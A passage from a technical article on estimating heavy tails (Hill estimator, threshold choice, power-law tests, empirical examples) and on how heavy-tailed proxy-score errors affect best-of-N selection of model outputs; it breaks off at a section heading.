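A shape of zero also doesn't mean a light tail. The lognormal and the Weibull with s < 1 have a limiting shape of zero, just like the exponential and the Gaussian. At the thresholds people use, the shapes of all but the exponential still differ noticeably from zero. The table shows what the two methods would give with unlimited data, using only the top 1% or the top 0.1% of each distribution. The shapes are calculated with an approximation described by Belzile and Davison, which replaces the limiting shape with its local value at the threshold.

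| Distribution | Hill α, top 1% | Hill α, top 0.1% | Shape ξ, top 1% | Shape ξ, top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 7.7 | 12 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| Exponential | 5.5 | 7.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Weibull, tail e^(−√x) | 2.7 | 3.9 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The Hill estimates for the Weibull and the lognormal stay below 4 even in the top 0.1%, which would wrongly suggest an infinite fourth moment. The two can be distinguished from the Pareto because their estimates rise with the threshold and the Pareto's don't. The sign of ξ is also informative at these thresholds, but detecting it takes a lot of data. For a ξ of 0.22 to be two standard errors above zero, about 125 values must exceed the threshold, which requires about 12,500 observations if the threshold is set at the top 1%.

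### Choosing the threshold

Every estimate so far depends on the threshold u. A high threshold leaves few values, so the estimate has a large variance, while a low one includes values from the body of the distribution, which may not resemble the tail. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways to choose u. The simplest is to fit the generalised Pareto distribution at a series of thresholds and take the lowest one above which the estimated shape stays constant within its error. They advise against keeping a fixed percentage of the data, because the theory requires that fraction to shrink as n grows, and they suggest keeping at least about 20 values.

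Methods for choosing the tail threshold can disagree widely on the same data. Belzile and Davison apply such methods to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova. The mean excess plot seems to straighten only towards 50 mm, but an automated version of the plot picks 13.58 mm, the lowest candidate threshold, which leaves 663 values above it. A rule based on how stable the Hill estimates are picks 47.6 mm, which leaves 54.

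Clauset and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the observed distribution function above the threshold and the fitted power law. They report good results in simulations when at least about 1,000 observations lie in the power-law region. *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (2018), however, reports a simulation with 2,000 observations and a tail that changes from one power law to another, in which the method's root-mean-square error for the tail index was about 31% above the lowest achievable. Belzile and Davison add that the method tends to set the threshold too high. This makes the estimate less precise, but Clauset and colleagues found in simulations that setting the threshold too low does more harm.

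Reporting a single tail index with a standard error is not enough. The standard error treats the threshold as known, so it leaves out what may be the largest source of uncertainty. A plot of the estimate over a range of thresholds shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of threshold.

### Power law or lognormal

The likelihood ratio test compares two candidate families directly. One fits both densities, p₁ for the power law and p₂ for the lognormal, to the same k values above the same threshold and computes

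R = log(p₁(Y₁)/p₂(Y₁)) + … + log(p₁(Y_k)/p₂(Y_k))

A positive R favours the power law. When R is small, chance alone can determine its sign, so the test divides R by s√k, where s is the standard deviation of the individual log-ratios. If neither family fits better, the result is approximately standard Gaussian, so a value between about −2 and 2 does not show which family fits better.

R only shows which of the two families fits better, and both may fit badly. Clauset and colleagues therefore first test the power law on its own. They simulate many data sets from the fitted power law, refit each one, and count how often the simulated data lie further from their own fit than the real data do. They reject the power law if this happens in 10% of cases or fewer. Passing is weak evidence for a power law when the sample is small, because with 100 observations, data drawn from lognormal and exponential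 distributions typically also passed.

They applied both tests to 24 data sets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws, from earthquakes to book sales. Seventeen passed the first test. The second ruled out the lognormal for only one of the 24, the sizes of web downloads, and that data set had already failed the first test. They rated only the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* "good", meaning that the power law fitted well and no alternative was plausible.

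The exponential was much easier to exclude, with the same comparison ruling it out for all but three data sets. So one can often show that a tail is heavier than exponential over the observed range, but it is much harder to tell which heavy-tailed family it belongs to. Knowing the family matters for determining whether the variance is finite.

### How tail estimates go wrong

A Hill plot can level off at the wrong tail index. In *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, Weron simulated 10,000 draws from a symmetric stable distribution with α = 1.8. The Hill plot levelled off at about 2.85 between k = 200 and k = 400, and came close to the true value only for k below 50. With α = 1.95, the plateau was at 4.4 to 4.6, and no k gave the true value. This happens because the crossover from Gaussian-like to power-law behaviour, described earlier, comes late. Even with a million draws at α = 1.8, good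 estimates required using no more than the top 0.04% of the data. A Hill estimate near 3 can therefore come from a distribution with infinite variance.

Methods that assume a stable distribution consider only values of α up to 2, and any α below 2 implies infinite variance. They can therefore report infinite variance for data from a Student t distribution with ν = 3, whose variance is finite. Weron finds that these methods work well on stable data but warns that on other data they may mislead more than the Hill estimator does. Part of the dispute over gradient noise concerns these estimators.

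Pooling data from sources with different spreads can produce what looks like a power law. Suppose 90% of errors come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, 9% from one with standard deviation 3, and 1% from one with standard deviation 10, all centred on zero. The probability of exceeding x falls from 0.047 at x = 2 to 0.0016 at x = 10, as it would for a power law with index 2.1. Beyond 20 it falls much faster, because the tail is Gaussian. But only one draw in a thousand exceeds about 13, so a sample of a thousand would show the apparent power law and almost none of the faster fall. Scores pooled over easy and difficult prompts may be such a mixture. Testing each prompt separately, or dividing each error by the typical spread for its prompt, removes the effect if there are enough observations per prompt.

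The standard errors above also assume independent observations. If all five values in the worked example were scores of near-identical answers to one prompt, they would amount to a single extreme event. Statisticians who study floods and rainfall have long handled this by grouping neighbouring extremes into clusters and keeping only the highest value from each. If extremes arrive in clusters of five on average, 100 values above the threshold come from only about 20 separate events, and a standard error calculated as if all 100 were independent can be too small by a factor of up to about √5. Gradients from successive training steps may also be dependent, because the parameters barely change between steps.

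Truncation and clipping hide heavy tails. If a system clips a Pareto quantity with α = 1.5 at 50, replacing larger values with 50, the Hill estimate rises to about 1.65 at a threshold of 10 and about 2.3 at a threshold of 25, where the variance looks finite. Raising the threshold usually reduces bias, but it makes this bias worse. If the limit is known, dividing the number of unclipped values above the threshold, rather than k, by the sum of all the logarithms corrects the estimate. If the limit is unknown, the warning signs are many identical values at the maximum and a mean excess that falls towards zero.

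Some authors give the tail estimate a different meaning when scores have a fixed maximum. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) scores candidate answers between 0 and 1 and uses a Hill-type estimate to measure how densely the scores crowd towards 1. Here, a "heavy tail" means that many answers score close to the maximum. This is unrelated to infinite moments, and the paper's index isn't comparable with α.

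### Events rarer than one in n

If an event has probability p, a sample of n independent draws misses it with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). This is 37% for p = 1/n and 90% for p = 1/(10n). Not seeing an event therefore barely helps distinguish an impossible event from one with probability 1/(10n). However, if an event never occurred in n draws, we can say with 95% confidence that its probability is below about 3/n.

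Any statement about rarer events comes from the fitted formula. Suppose the five values in the worked example were the only ones above 10 in a sample of 100. A Pareto tail then puts the level that one draw in 10,000 exceeds at

10 · (0.05/0.0001)^(1/α) = 10 · 500^(1/α)

This level is about 420 with α̂ = 1.67 and about 120 with α̂ = 2.5, the estimate without the largest value. The 95% interval for α gives levels from about 60 to nearly a million, and even this range holds only if the Pareto form is correct.

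A sample of n outputs reveals little about events much rarer than one in n, so studying one-in-a-billion outputs by plain sampling would take billions of samples. Kwa and colleagues therefore also used an optimiser to search for inputs with high rewards. Such a search can find extreme scores, but it doesn't measure how often the policy would produce them.

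## Which quantities have been found heavy-tailed

Measured tail indices range from about 0.35, for the number of records stolen in a data breach, to about 3, for changes in stock prices. The mean is infinite at the lower end of this range, and even the variance is finite at the upper end. The index also depends on the scale of measurement. If Y has a power-law tail with index α, then for any c > 0

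P(Y^c > x) = P(Y > x^(1/c)), which falls like x^(−α/c)

Squaring a quantity therefore halves its index, and taking the square root doubles it.

### Stock returns

In *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues measured about 40 million five-minute changes in the stock prices of the 1,000 largest US companies in 1994 and 1995. They divided each company's changes by their standard deviation. Between 2 and 100 standard deviations, the tail followed a power law with index 3.1 ± 0.03 for gains and 2.84 ± 0.12 for losses. A second method, which extrapolates the local slope of the tail to infinitely large changes, gave 2.84 for gains and 2.73 for losses.

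An index near 3 implies a finite variance and rules out the stable distributions that earlier researchers had proposed for prices. Weron's simulations showed that a stable distribution with α = 1.8 can also give a Hill estimate near 3. That objection is weaker here because the slope stays near 3 out to 100 standard deviations, where a stable tail would already have flattened to 1.8.

The quoted errors are probably too small, because prices of different companies move together. Dividing by one standard deviation per company also leaves calm and turbulent periods mixed, and this mixture can produce part of the tail on its own.

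Other measurements give a wider range. *Financial Return Distributions* (2021) cites indices from 2.5 to 4 for individual stocks, notes that some assets have no power-law tail, and concludes that the cubic pattern isn't a law. For the S&P 500, *Lévy-Flow Models* (2026) reports a Hill estimate of 2.52 for the tail index and an excess kurtosis of 10.59. If the tail index is below 4, the true kurtosis is infinite, so 10.59 describes only that sample.

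According to *Financial Return Distributions*, the economist Xavier Gabaix and his co-workers explained the cubic tail through trading volume. In their explanation, volume has a tail index of 1.5 and price changes grow like the square root of volume, which doubles the index to 3. *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) lists competing explanations that also attribute the heavy tail to the market itself, including multiplicative growth and herding among investors.

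### Cities, wars, earthquakes and wealth

The table gives results from the 24 data sets of Clauset and colleagues. Each tail index is their density exponent minus 1, and the ± figures are their standard errors.

| Quantity | Values in the tail | Tail index α | Power law | Against a lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of US cities, 2000 | 580 | 1.37 ± 0.08 | plausible | undecided |
| Battle deaths per 10,000 people, wars of 1816–1980 | 70 | 0.7 ± 0.2 | plausible | undecided |
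| Maximum ground motion, Californian earthquakes | 11,697 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | rejected | lognormal fits better |
| Net worth of the 400 richest Americans, 2003 | 302 | 1.3 ± 0.1 | rejected | undecided |
| Sightings per North American bird species, 2003 | 66 | 1.1 ± 0.2 | plausible | undecided |
| Occurrences per word, *Moby Dick* | 2,958 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | plausible | no convincing alternative |

The test rejected a power law for earthquakes partly because the dataset was so large. With 11,697 earthquakes, the test can detect a slight bend in the tail, but with 70 wars it would miss a large bend. A power law multiplied by an exponential cut-off fitted the earthquakes far better, which makes physical sense because no rupture can be larger than the fault system it runs through.

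Whether earthquake sizes are heavy-tailed also depends on the scale used to measure them. Magnitude is roughly the logarithm of ground motion. Since the logarithm of a power-law quantity has an exponential tail, magnitude is light-tailed even though ground motion is heavy-tailed. Radiated energy grows roughly like ground motion to the power 1.5, which would lower the tail index from 0.64 to about 0.43 and make the tail heavier still.

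The usual explanation for the distribution of city sizes is random proportional growth, which by itself leads to an approximately lognormal distribution. If cities also can't shrink below a minimum size, the same process produces a power law. Knowing that growth is proportional therefore isn't enough to tell whether sizes are lognormal or follow a power law.

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) includes city sizes among quantities with an index of about 1. The American estimate of 1.37 is more than four standard errors above that value. It uses only cities of more than about 52,000 people. A different threshold or country could give a different index.

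The war data don't settle whether the mean is finite, because the estimated tail exponent, 0.7 ± 0.2, is compatible with values slightly above 1. Deaths per 10,000 people also can't exceed 10,000, and the worst war in the data reached 382, so the power law could continue for at most another factor of 26. If each stage of escalation multiplies the number of people fighting, the result could resemble either a lognormal or a power law, so this mechanism doesn't settle the question either.

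Wealth is an awkward case. The power law is a poor fit, but the lognormal fits no better.

### Losses from cyber incidents

Cyber incidents have some of the heaviest tails on record, although the tail index depends on what researchers count. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found an index of 0.7 ± 0.1 for personal identities lost per event. They explained it by the sizes of organisations, which have an index of about 1. The largest possible loss grows as size to the power 1.3, which gives a loss index of 1/1.3, or about 0.77. With an index of 0.7, doubling the observation period multiplies the total loss by about 2.7, because a longer period is likely to include a larger record event.

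The index fell after Maillart and Sornette described it as exceptionally stable. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) finds that the index for hacking breaches at US organisations dropped from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. For the 167 breaches of more than 25,000 records since 2014, it estimates an index of 0.35 ± 0.03.

A pure Pareto distribution fits these breaches significantly worse than either a lognormal or a Pareto with a maximum, but the data don't show which of those two fits better. A maximum is plausible, because nobody can steal more records than the largest database holds. For forecasting, the paper uses an index of 0.35, a minimum of 10,000 records and a maximum of 10 billion, which give a mean breach of about 43 million records. This mean depends heavily on the maximum, which nobody knows accurately. Raising the maximum tenfold would multiply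 the mean by about 4.5.

The number of stolen records is also a poor guide to the tail of the cost. The same paper cites one study in which cost grows as the number of records to the power 0.76, and another, which included larger breaches, in which the power is 0.3. Dividing the tail index of the number of records, 0.35, by these powers gives tail indices for cost of about 0.46 and 1.2, so the mean cost is infinite in the first case and finite in the second. Variation in cost among breaches of the same size could make the tail heavier.

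Direct estimates disagree as well. Chen and Wang cite studies that put the index of cyber losses at 0.6 to 0.7. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) reports a "tail index" of 0.81 for a set of cyber complaints, 87% of which concern fraud. In that paper, "tail index" means the shape parameter ξ, so α is 1/0.81, or about 1.2.

The most recent estimate is for events with several victims. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to group insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into more than 150 such events, and gave more weight to years with fewer claims. The number of victims per event had a tail index of 0.74, so an event with ten times as many victims is about 5.5 times as rare. The power law passed its test, but the comparison with a lognormal was inconclusive.

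Henderson and colleagues then estimated by extrapolation that an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data would occur about every 206 years. However, the standard deviation of this waiting time across their resampled data sets was 621 years. They also estimated that such an event would cause a loss of around $200 billion, which assumes that cost is proportional to the number of victims, but the event with the most victims wasn't the most expensive.

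Infinite-mean models are common for other large losses too. Chen and Wang list indices of about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta and 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents. For banks' operational losses, such as fraud and system failures, they cite estimates from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight business lines. Six of the eight estimates were below 1, but only two significantly so.

### Words and classes in training data

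Text used to train language models has the uneven word frequencies of ordinary language. *Moby Dick* contains 18,855 different words. The most common one occurs 14,086 times, making up about 7% of the text, while 84% of the different words occur six times or fewer. Language researchers usually describe this pattern by rank. If word counts have tail index α, the r-th most common word occurs about r^(−1/α) times as often as the most common one. An index of 0.95 therefore corresponds to Zipf's law with a rank exponent of about 1.05.

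A common explanation for the heavy tail of word frequencies is that writers tend to repeat words they have already used, which makes frequent words even more frequent. Whatever its cause, the tail exists in the text before training starts. Language models usually process text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The usual methods for building a vocabulary split rare words into more common fragments but keep very common words as single tokens. This makes the rare end of the distribution less extreme.

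The frequency of classes in an image collection depends on how people assembled it. The bird survey in the table recorded 591 species, with an average of 3,384 sightings per species and a maximum of 138,705. A training set of photographs in the same proportions would contain dozens of times as many images of some species as of the average one, and very few images of many others. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, has no such tail because its designers chose exactly 6,000 images for each of its ten classes.

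For birds, the data rule out neither the power law nor the lognormal, and only 66 species lie in the fitted tail. A developer deciding whether to collect more examples of a rare class needs to know how many the class has now, and can count them without knowing which distribution fits.

### Spectra of trained weight matrices

A neural-network layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The eigenvalues of WᵀW measure how strongly the layer stretches inputs in different directions. Before training, the entries of W are independent random numbers, and the eigenvalues for a large matrix approximately follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. This distribution has an upper bound, so its tail is light. After training, some eigenvalues are much larger than the rest.

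In their theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation, Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed that the large eigenvalues follow a power law whose exponent predicts a network's quality without test data. According to *HTMuon* (2026), which bases a training method on the theory, researchers measure the exponent by fitting a density proportional to λ^(−a) to the eigenvalues λ between a lower and an upper limit. They take a smaller a as a sign of better training. Because a is a density exponent, the tail index is a − 1.

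Formal tests have given little support to the power law itself. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) tested the dense layers of large pretrained image networks, including AlexNet and VGG19. The test accepted a power law for only the third dense layer of AlexNet. For the other layers, either the test rejected the power law or a power law with an exponential cut-off fitted better.

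A newer model of the spectrum has the cut-off built in. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, fit a distribution whose density at large x behaves like a power of x multiplied by e^(−βx). This distribution is light-tailed by the exponential test. In this literature, "heavy-tailed" means that the eigenvalues spread over a wide range, and does not imply infinite moments.

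Wilson and colleagues also tested whether the spectrum predicts quality, using a quantity they call the free energy, for which lower values should mean better models. With its one adjustable parameter at the best value, it equals

constant + ½ · log(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues)

When three eigenvalues are equal, the ratio of their arithmetic mean to their geometric mean is 1. Eigenvalues of 0.1, 1 and 10 have an arithmetic mean of 3.7 and a geometric mean of 1, so their ratio is 3.7. The free energy is therefore lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavier tails are always better.

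The theory of Wilson and colleagues gives tail weight a limited role. The fitted distribution has two parameters, κ and β, and raising κ or lowering β, with the other held fixed, makes large eigenvalues more common. They prove that each κ has a best ratio κ/β, and that the free energy at this ratio falls as κ rises. The ratio also fixes the mean eigenvalue, so the free energy can fall only if the eigenvalues become more even.

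The measurements support some connection with quality. Using only the last layer's weights, Wilson and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.71 between free energy and accuracy among pretrained image networks. The correlation was −0.66 for six Pythia language models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. With only six models, chance would produce a rank correlation of 0.77 or more in either direction about one time in ten. The models in each family also differ in size, and larger models tend to be more accurate anyway. Free energy did not correlate with accuracy for vision transformers, or for networks that randomly switch off units before the last layer (dropout). The older exponent-based measures did no better on these networks.

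When ResNet50, an image network, was trained, its test error was lowest when κ/β reached its predicted best value. But Wilson and colleagues set the adjustable parameter from the weights at the point of lowest test error, so the agreement isn't an independent test of the prediction. A developer couldn't yet use this method to decide when to stop training.

### How training can create a heavy tail

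Large eigenvalues can arise from strong correlations among the weights or from heavy tails in the individual weights. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) distinguishes these two causes and considers a combination possible. Wilson and colleagues favour a model based on correlations, because trained matrices can have widely spread eigenvalues without heavy-tailed entries. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) compares several candidate mechanisms and notes that they are hard to turn into a rigorous statistical model.

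Training can make individual weights heavy-tailed even when the data are Gaussian. Raj, Barsbey and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, describe earlier proofs of this for models that see a fresh batch of data at every step. The simplest case has one weight θ, which predicts a target y as θx. If the loss is half the squared error, the step size is η and each batch contains one example, then a training step is

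θ_new = (1 − ηx²) · θ_old + ηxy

Each step multiplies the weight by a random factor and adds a random amount. This resembles the growth of cities with a minimum size, where the added amount likewise keeps the quantity from shrinking to nothing. Occasionally a run of factors larger than 1 in absolute value makes θ very large. The tail index is the positive α that solves

E[|1 − ηx²|^α] = 1

If x and y are independent standard Gaussians, setting α = 2 gives 1 − 2η + 3η² = 1, so η = 2/3. At this step size, the variance of the weight is infinite. A step size of about 0.38 gives α = 4. Larger steps and smaller batches make the tail heavier. This tail comes entirely from the training procedure, since x and y are light-tailed.

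The result concerns the value of one weight over a long training run, so it doesn't imply that the spectrum of a weight matrix, which describes all the matrix's weights at one moment, is heavy-tailed. Raj and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of training, that heavier tails reduce a bound on the generalisation error (the gap between training and test error) only up to a threshold. So even when training produces heavy tails, heavier ones don't necessarily mean a better model.

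### Very large activations

Activations are the vectors of numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. In many large language models, a few coordinates of these vectors take values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. These outliers can cause large rounding errors when engineers store activations as 8-bit integers to save memory and time. Suppose the largest activation is 1,000 and most are around 1. Spreading the integers from −127 to 127 over the whole range makes each step about 7.9, so most activations round to zero because they are smaller than about 3.9 in absolute value. Engineers can avoid this by storing the outlier coordinates at higher precision or by giving groups of coordinates separate scales.

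The large activations tend to recur in the same coordinates for very different texts, which suggests that they come from something the network learned rather than from extreme inputs. A mixture of a few large coordinates and many ordinary ones describes the activations better than a power law does. A Hill estimate from the pooled coordinates would therefore be of little use for predicting how large the next value could be.

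*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* cites work that links power laws in the spectra of activation matrices to scaling laws, the regular decline of a model's loss as its size and training time grow. A spectrum can follow a power law even when no single activation is extreme.

### Light-tailed quantities

Accuracy, probabilities, pass-or-fail results and ratings from 1 to 10 are all light-tailed because they are bounded. If the proxy U and the true value V both lie between 0 and 1, the error X lies between −1 and 1 and is also light-tailed. A bound far above the typical values, such as 10,000 deaths per 10,000 people for wars, makes little practical difference to whether a quantity behaves as heavy-tailed. Reward models usually produce scores with no fixed maximum, so their tails need testing.

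Averaging independent bounded scores makes large deviations even less likely. The average of n independent scores between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). For 100 scores and t = 0.2, this bound is about 0.0003.

Logarithms are often light-tailed even when the original quantity isn't, as with earthquake magnitudes. A language model's loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. If the model itself generates the tokens from a vocabulary of size N, then

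P(−log p > x) ≤ N · e^(−x)

because at most N tokens have a probability below e^(−x). The loss on a single generated token is therefore light-tailed. On human text the bound can fail, since a model may give a tiny probability to something people write fairly often.

Dividing by a bounded quantity can produce a heavy tail. Chen and Wang give the example of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its reciprocal exceeds x with probability 1/x, so it has a tail index of 1 and an infinite mean. Methods that reweight samples by dividing by a probability can also produce heavy tails whenever that probability can come close to zero.

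## Selecting the highest-scoring candidate

Suppose a developer discards every output whose proxy score U is below a threshold t. The mean of V among the remaining outputs is E[V | U ≥ t], and the question is how it changes as t rises. Best-of-N can be analyzed the same way, with the second-highest score as the threshold, because given that score, the winner has the same distribution as a random draw that exceeds it. A larger N means a higher threshold. Training with a penalty works differently and needs separate theorems.

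### Gaussian value and Gaussian error

If V and X are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variances σ_V² and σ_X², then

E[V | U = u] = u · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

V rises in proportion to U, but more slowly. With equal variances, a high score is on average half true value and half error. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an average V of about 2.3 standard deviations, and the highest-scoring of a million about 3.4. Selecting on V itself would give 3.2 and 4.9. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, describe such a proxy as inefficient but not doomed, since more selection always yields more V.

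When V and X are Gaussian, a high U most likely combines a moderately large V with a moderately large X. When the tails are heavy, a high U most likely comes from only one of them being very large, by the single-big-jump principle.

### Error with the heavier tail

If V has density f_V and is independent of X, then among outputs with U ≥ t its density is proportional to f_V(v) · w(v), where

w(v) = F̄_X(t − v) / F̄_X(t)

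The weight w(v) is the probability that an output with V = v passes the threshold, divided by the probability that an output with V = 0 does. For v = 2 and t = 10, the weight is about 80 million if the error X is a standard Gaussian, but only about 2 if X is Pareto with α = 3. In the Pareto case, it falls to 1.06 at t = 100. When the error is heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually makes good and bad outputs about equally likely to pass.

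Kwa and colleagues turn this into a theorem. It assumes that V and X are independent and that

- V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential;
- t^p · F̄_V(t)/F̄_X(t) → 0 for some p > 1, so that the tail of V is lighter by more than a factor of t.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t grows. In the limit, selecting on the proxy U gives the same average V as no selection, a failure called catastrophic Goodhart.

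The proof splits the possible values of V into four ranges, using a function h(t) that grows without limit but very slowly.

- Values below −h(t) are rare to begin with, and they need an even larger error to pass.
- Between −h(t) and h(t), the weight w(v) is close to 1, so V keeps its ordinary distribution.
- Between h(t) and t − h(t), both V and X have to be fairly large, which is much less likely than one very large X.
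- Above t − h(t), V reaches the threshold almost alone, which is much less likely than X doing so because X has the heavier tail.

The range around zero therefore contributes the ordinary mean of V, and the contributions of the other ranges vanish.

For two power laws, the third condition requires the tail index of V to exceed that of X by more than 1. Suppose the difference is smaller, with an index of 3 for V and 2.5 for X. The fraction of selected outputs that passed because of a large V shrinks like t^(−0.5). But those outputs have a V of about t or more, so they add roughly t^0.5 to the mean of V, which therefore grows without limit. The average selected output keeps improving as t rises, but only because of increasingly rare exceptions. A typical selected output is no better than a random one, and a developer who selects only once will probably get a typical output.

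The theorem describes a limit, and V usually rises before it falls. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N for N from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials at each N and standard deviations of 2 for V and 1 for the error. With Gaussian errors, V rose throughout. With lognormal errors or t errors with ν = 3 or 5, V rose at first, then began to fall at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of the six combinations of V and error distributions. In the sixth, where V had a t distribution with ν = 10 and the errors had ν = 5, the peak came near the end of the range, so the evidence for a decline is weak. With errors from the one-sided Lévy distribution, whose tail index is 1/2, V never rose noticeably above its mean.

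The turn comes roughly where the largest errors overtake the largest values of V. For a Gaussian V and t errors with ν = 3, the typical largest V among 1,000 candidates is 6.2 and the typical largest error is 5.9. Among 10,000 candidates, they are 7.4 and 12.8. After the turn, errors produce most of the extreme scores, even though they account for only a fifth of the variance of U.

### Value with the heavier tail

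The theorem applies whichever of the two terms is the error. If V is subexponential and X has a tail lighter by more than a factor of t, then E[X | U ≥ t] → E[X]. The mean error of the selected outputs therefore approaches the overall mean error, and V rises one for one with U. A heavy-tailed proxy is not a bad sign in itself, because the heavy tail may come from the true value.

If V and X have the same heavy-tailed distribution, a selected output's score comes almost entirely from one of them, with equal probability for each. The effect of a small difference between V and X depends on the distribution family. Suppose X has the Weibull tail e^(−√x) and V has the same shape at half the scale. As the threshold t rises, the ratio of V's tail to X's falls faster than any power of t, and the mean of V among selected outputs returns to its overall mean. If both are Pareto with α = 1.5 and V has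 half the scale, the ratio stays constant. V then accounts for about 26% of the extreme scores at every high threshold, and its mean among selected outputs keeps growing with t.

### Error lighter than every exponential

Kwa and colleagues also prove a theorem in the opposite direction. Suppose V and X are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and

F̄_X(t + 1) / F̄_X(t) → 0

Then E[V | U ≥ t] → ∞, however light or heavy the tail of V is. Gaussian and bounded errors satisfy the condition. For any level c, an output with V below c needs an error at least 1 larger to pass the threshold than an output with V above c + 1 does. The condition makes that extra unit of error arbitrarily unlikely as t grows, so among the outputs that pass, those with V above c + 1 eventually far outnumber those with V below c. Since c can be as large as we like, the mean of V grows without bound.

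A light-tailed error isn't enough for this result. For an exponential error with mean 1, the ratio in the condition stays at e^(−1). The weight w(v) is e^v at every threshold above v, and applying it to a standard Gaussian V shifts the distribution up by 1. So the selected mean of V levels off at 1, although V is unbounded and both V and the error are light-tailed.

The condition also excludes errors whose tails fall in large jumps. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the technical sequel to the post by Thomas and Kwa, points out that the selected mean may then have no limit. Suppose the error X takes only the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities proportional to e^(−x), and V is a standard Gaussian. As the threshold rises above 64, V at first has to make up the difference, so its selected mean climbs. Once V would have to exceed about 11, an error of 128 is more likely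 than an error of 64 with so large a V, and the selected mean of V drops back to about zero. The same rise and fall occurs above 128 and each later value of X, with a higher peak each time.

### Three regimes for a bounded true value

Correctness and most ratings have a maximum, so V can't grow without limit. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what happens to a bounded V with an independent error. Let p_X be the density of the error, and let

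λ = limit of −(d/dx) log p_X(x) as x → ∞

This is the rate at which the error's tail eventually decays. At a very high score u, the density of the error needed by an output with value v is p_X(u − v), which is roughly p_X(u) · e^(λv). An extreme score therefore multiplies the original probability of each value v by e^(λv), up to a constant, and the selected mean of V tends to

E[V · e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)]

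For Gaussian errors, λ is infinite and the selected mean of V tends to the maximum of V. For errors with an exponential tail, λ is finite and the selected mean levels off between the ordinary mean and the maximum. For Student t, Pareto, lognormal and heavy-tailed Weibull errors, λ is zero and the selected mean returns to the ordinary mean.

If V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and the two are equally likely before scoring, then the odds that an answer with score u is correct are p_X(u − 1)/p_X(u). For standard Gaussian errors, these odds are e^(u − 1/2), which grows without limit. For errors from a Laplace distribution (a two-sided exponential) with scale 1, the odds are e at every score above 1, a probability of 0.73. For t errors with ν = 3, the odds are ((3 + u²)/(3 + (u − 1)²))². The probability then peaks at 0.76, at a score of about 2.3, and falls to 0.60 at a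 score of 10 and 0.51 at 100.

The next table gives the probability that the best of N answers is correct.

| Error | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Student t, ν = 3 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

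With Laplace errors, selection achieves nearly its full benefit by N = 10, and further candidates add little. With Gaussian errors, extra candidates keep helping, but slowly, and selection still fails 3% of the time at N = 1,000. A perfect judge would fail only if all N answers were incorrect, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 at N = 10.

With t errors, the best N is 5 for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3 and between 22 and 24 for ν = 5. Gui and colleagues found the same values whether the scale of the error was 1 or 3, so the tail index determines where the peak is, and the scale mainly determines how high it is. After the peak, the advantage over a random answer shrinks like N^(−1/ν), which is faster when the tails are heavier.

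When ν is large, the selected V can return to its mean too slowly to matter. In simulations with a uniformly distributed V and up to 512 candidates, the selected V was clearly falling by N = 512 for every ν from 2.5 to 6. The results were mixed for ν = 10, and for ν = 30 the selected V was still rising at N = 512. A t distribution with ν = 30 is heavy-tailed, so the selected V must eventually return to its mean, but a developer who never draws more than 512 candidates would not see it fall.

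Gui and colleagues also show when a downturn is possible. If the error's density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards, then a higher score never implies a lower expected V, and a larger N never lowers the expected V. Gaussian and Laplace densities are log-concave. For any independent error whose density isn't log-concave, there is a two-valued V whose expected value falls as the score rises over some range.

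The regime can depend on a rare component of the error. Suppose one error in a million comes from a power law and the rest are Gaussian. As N grows, the power law comes to supply nearly all the extreme scores, and the selected candidate's expected V returns to the mean of V. The rare component has little effect at small N, because it changes the expected V by at most N/1,000,000 of the range of V, or a thousandth of the range at N = 1,000.

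### Errors that depend on the true value

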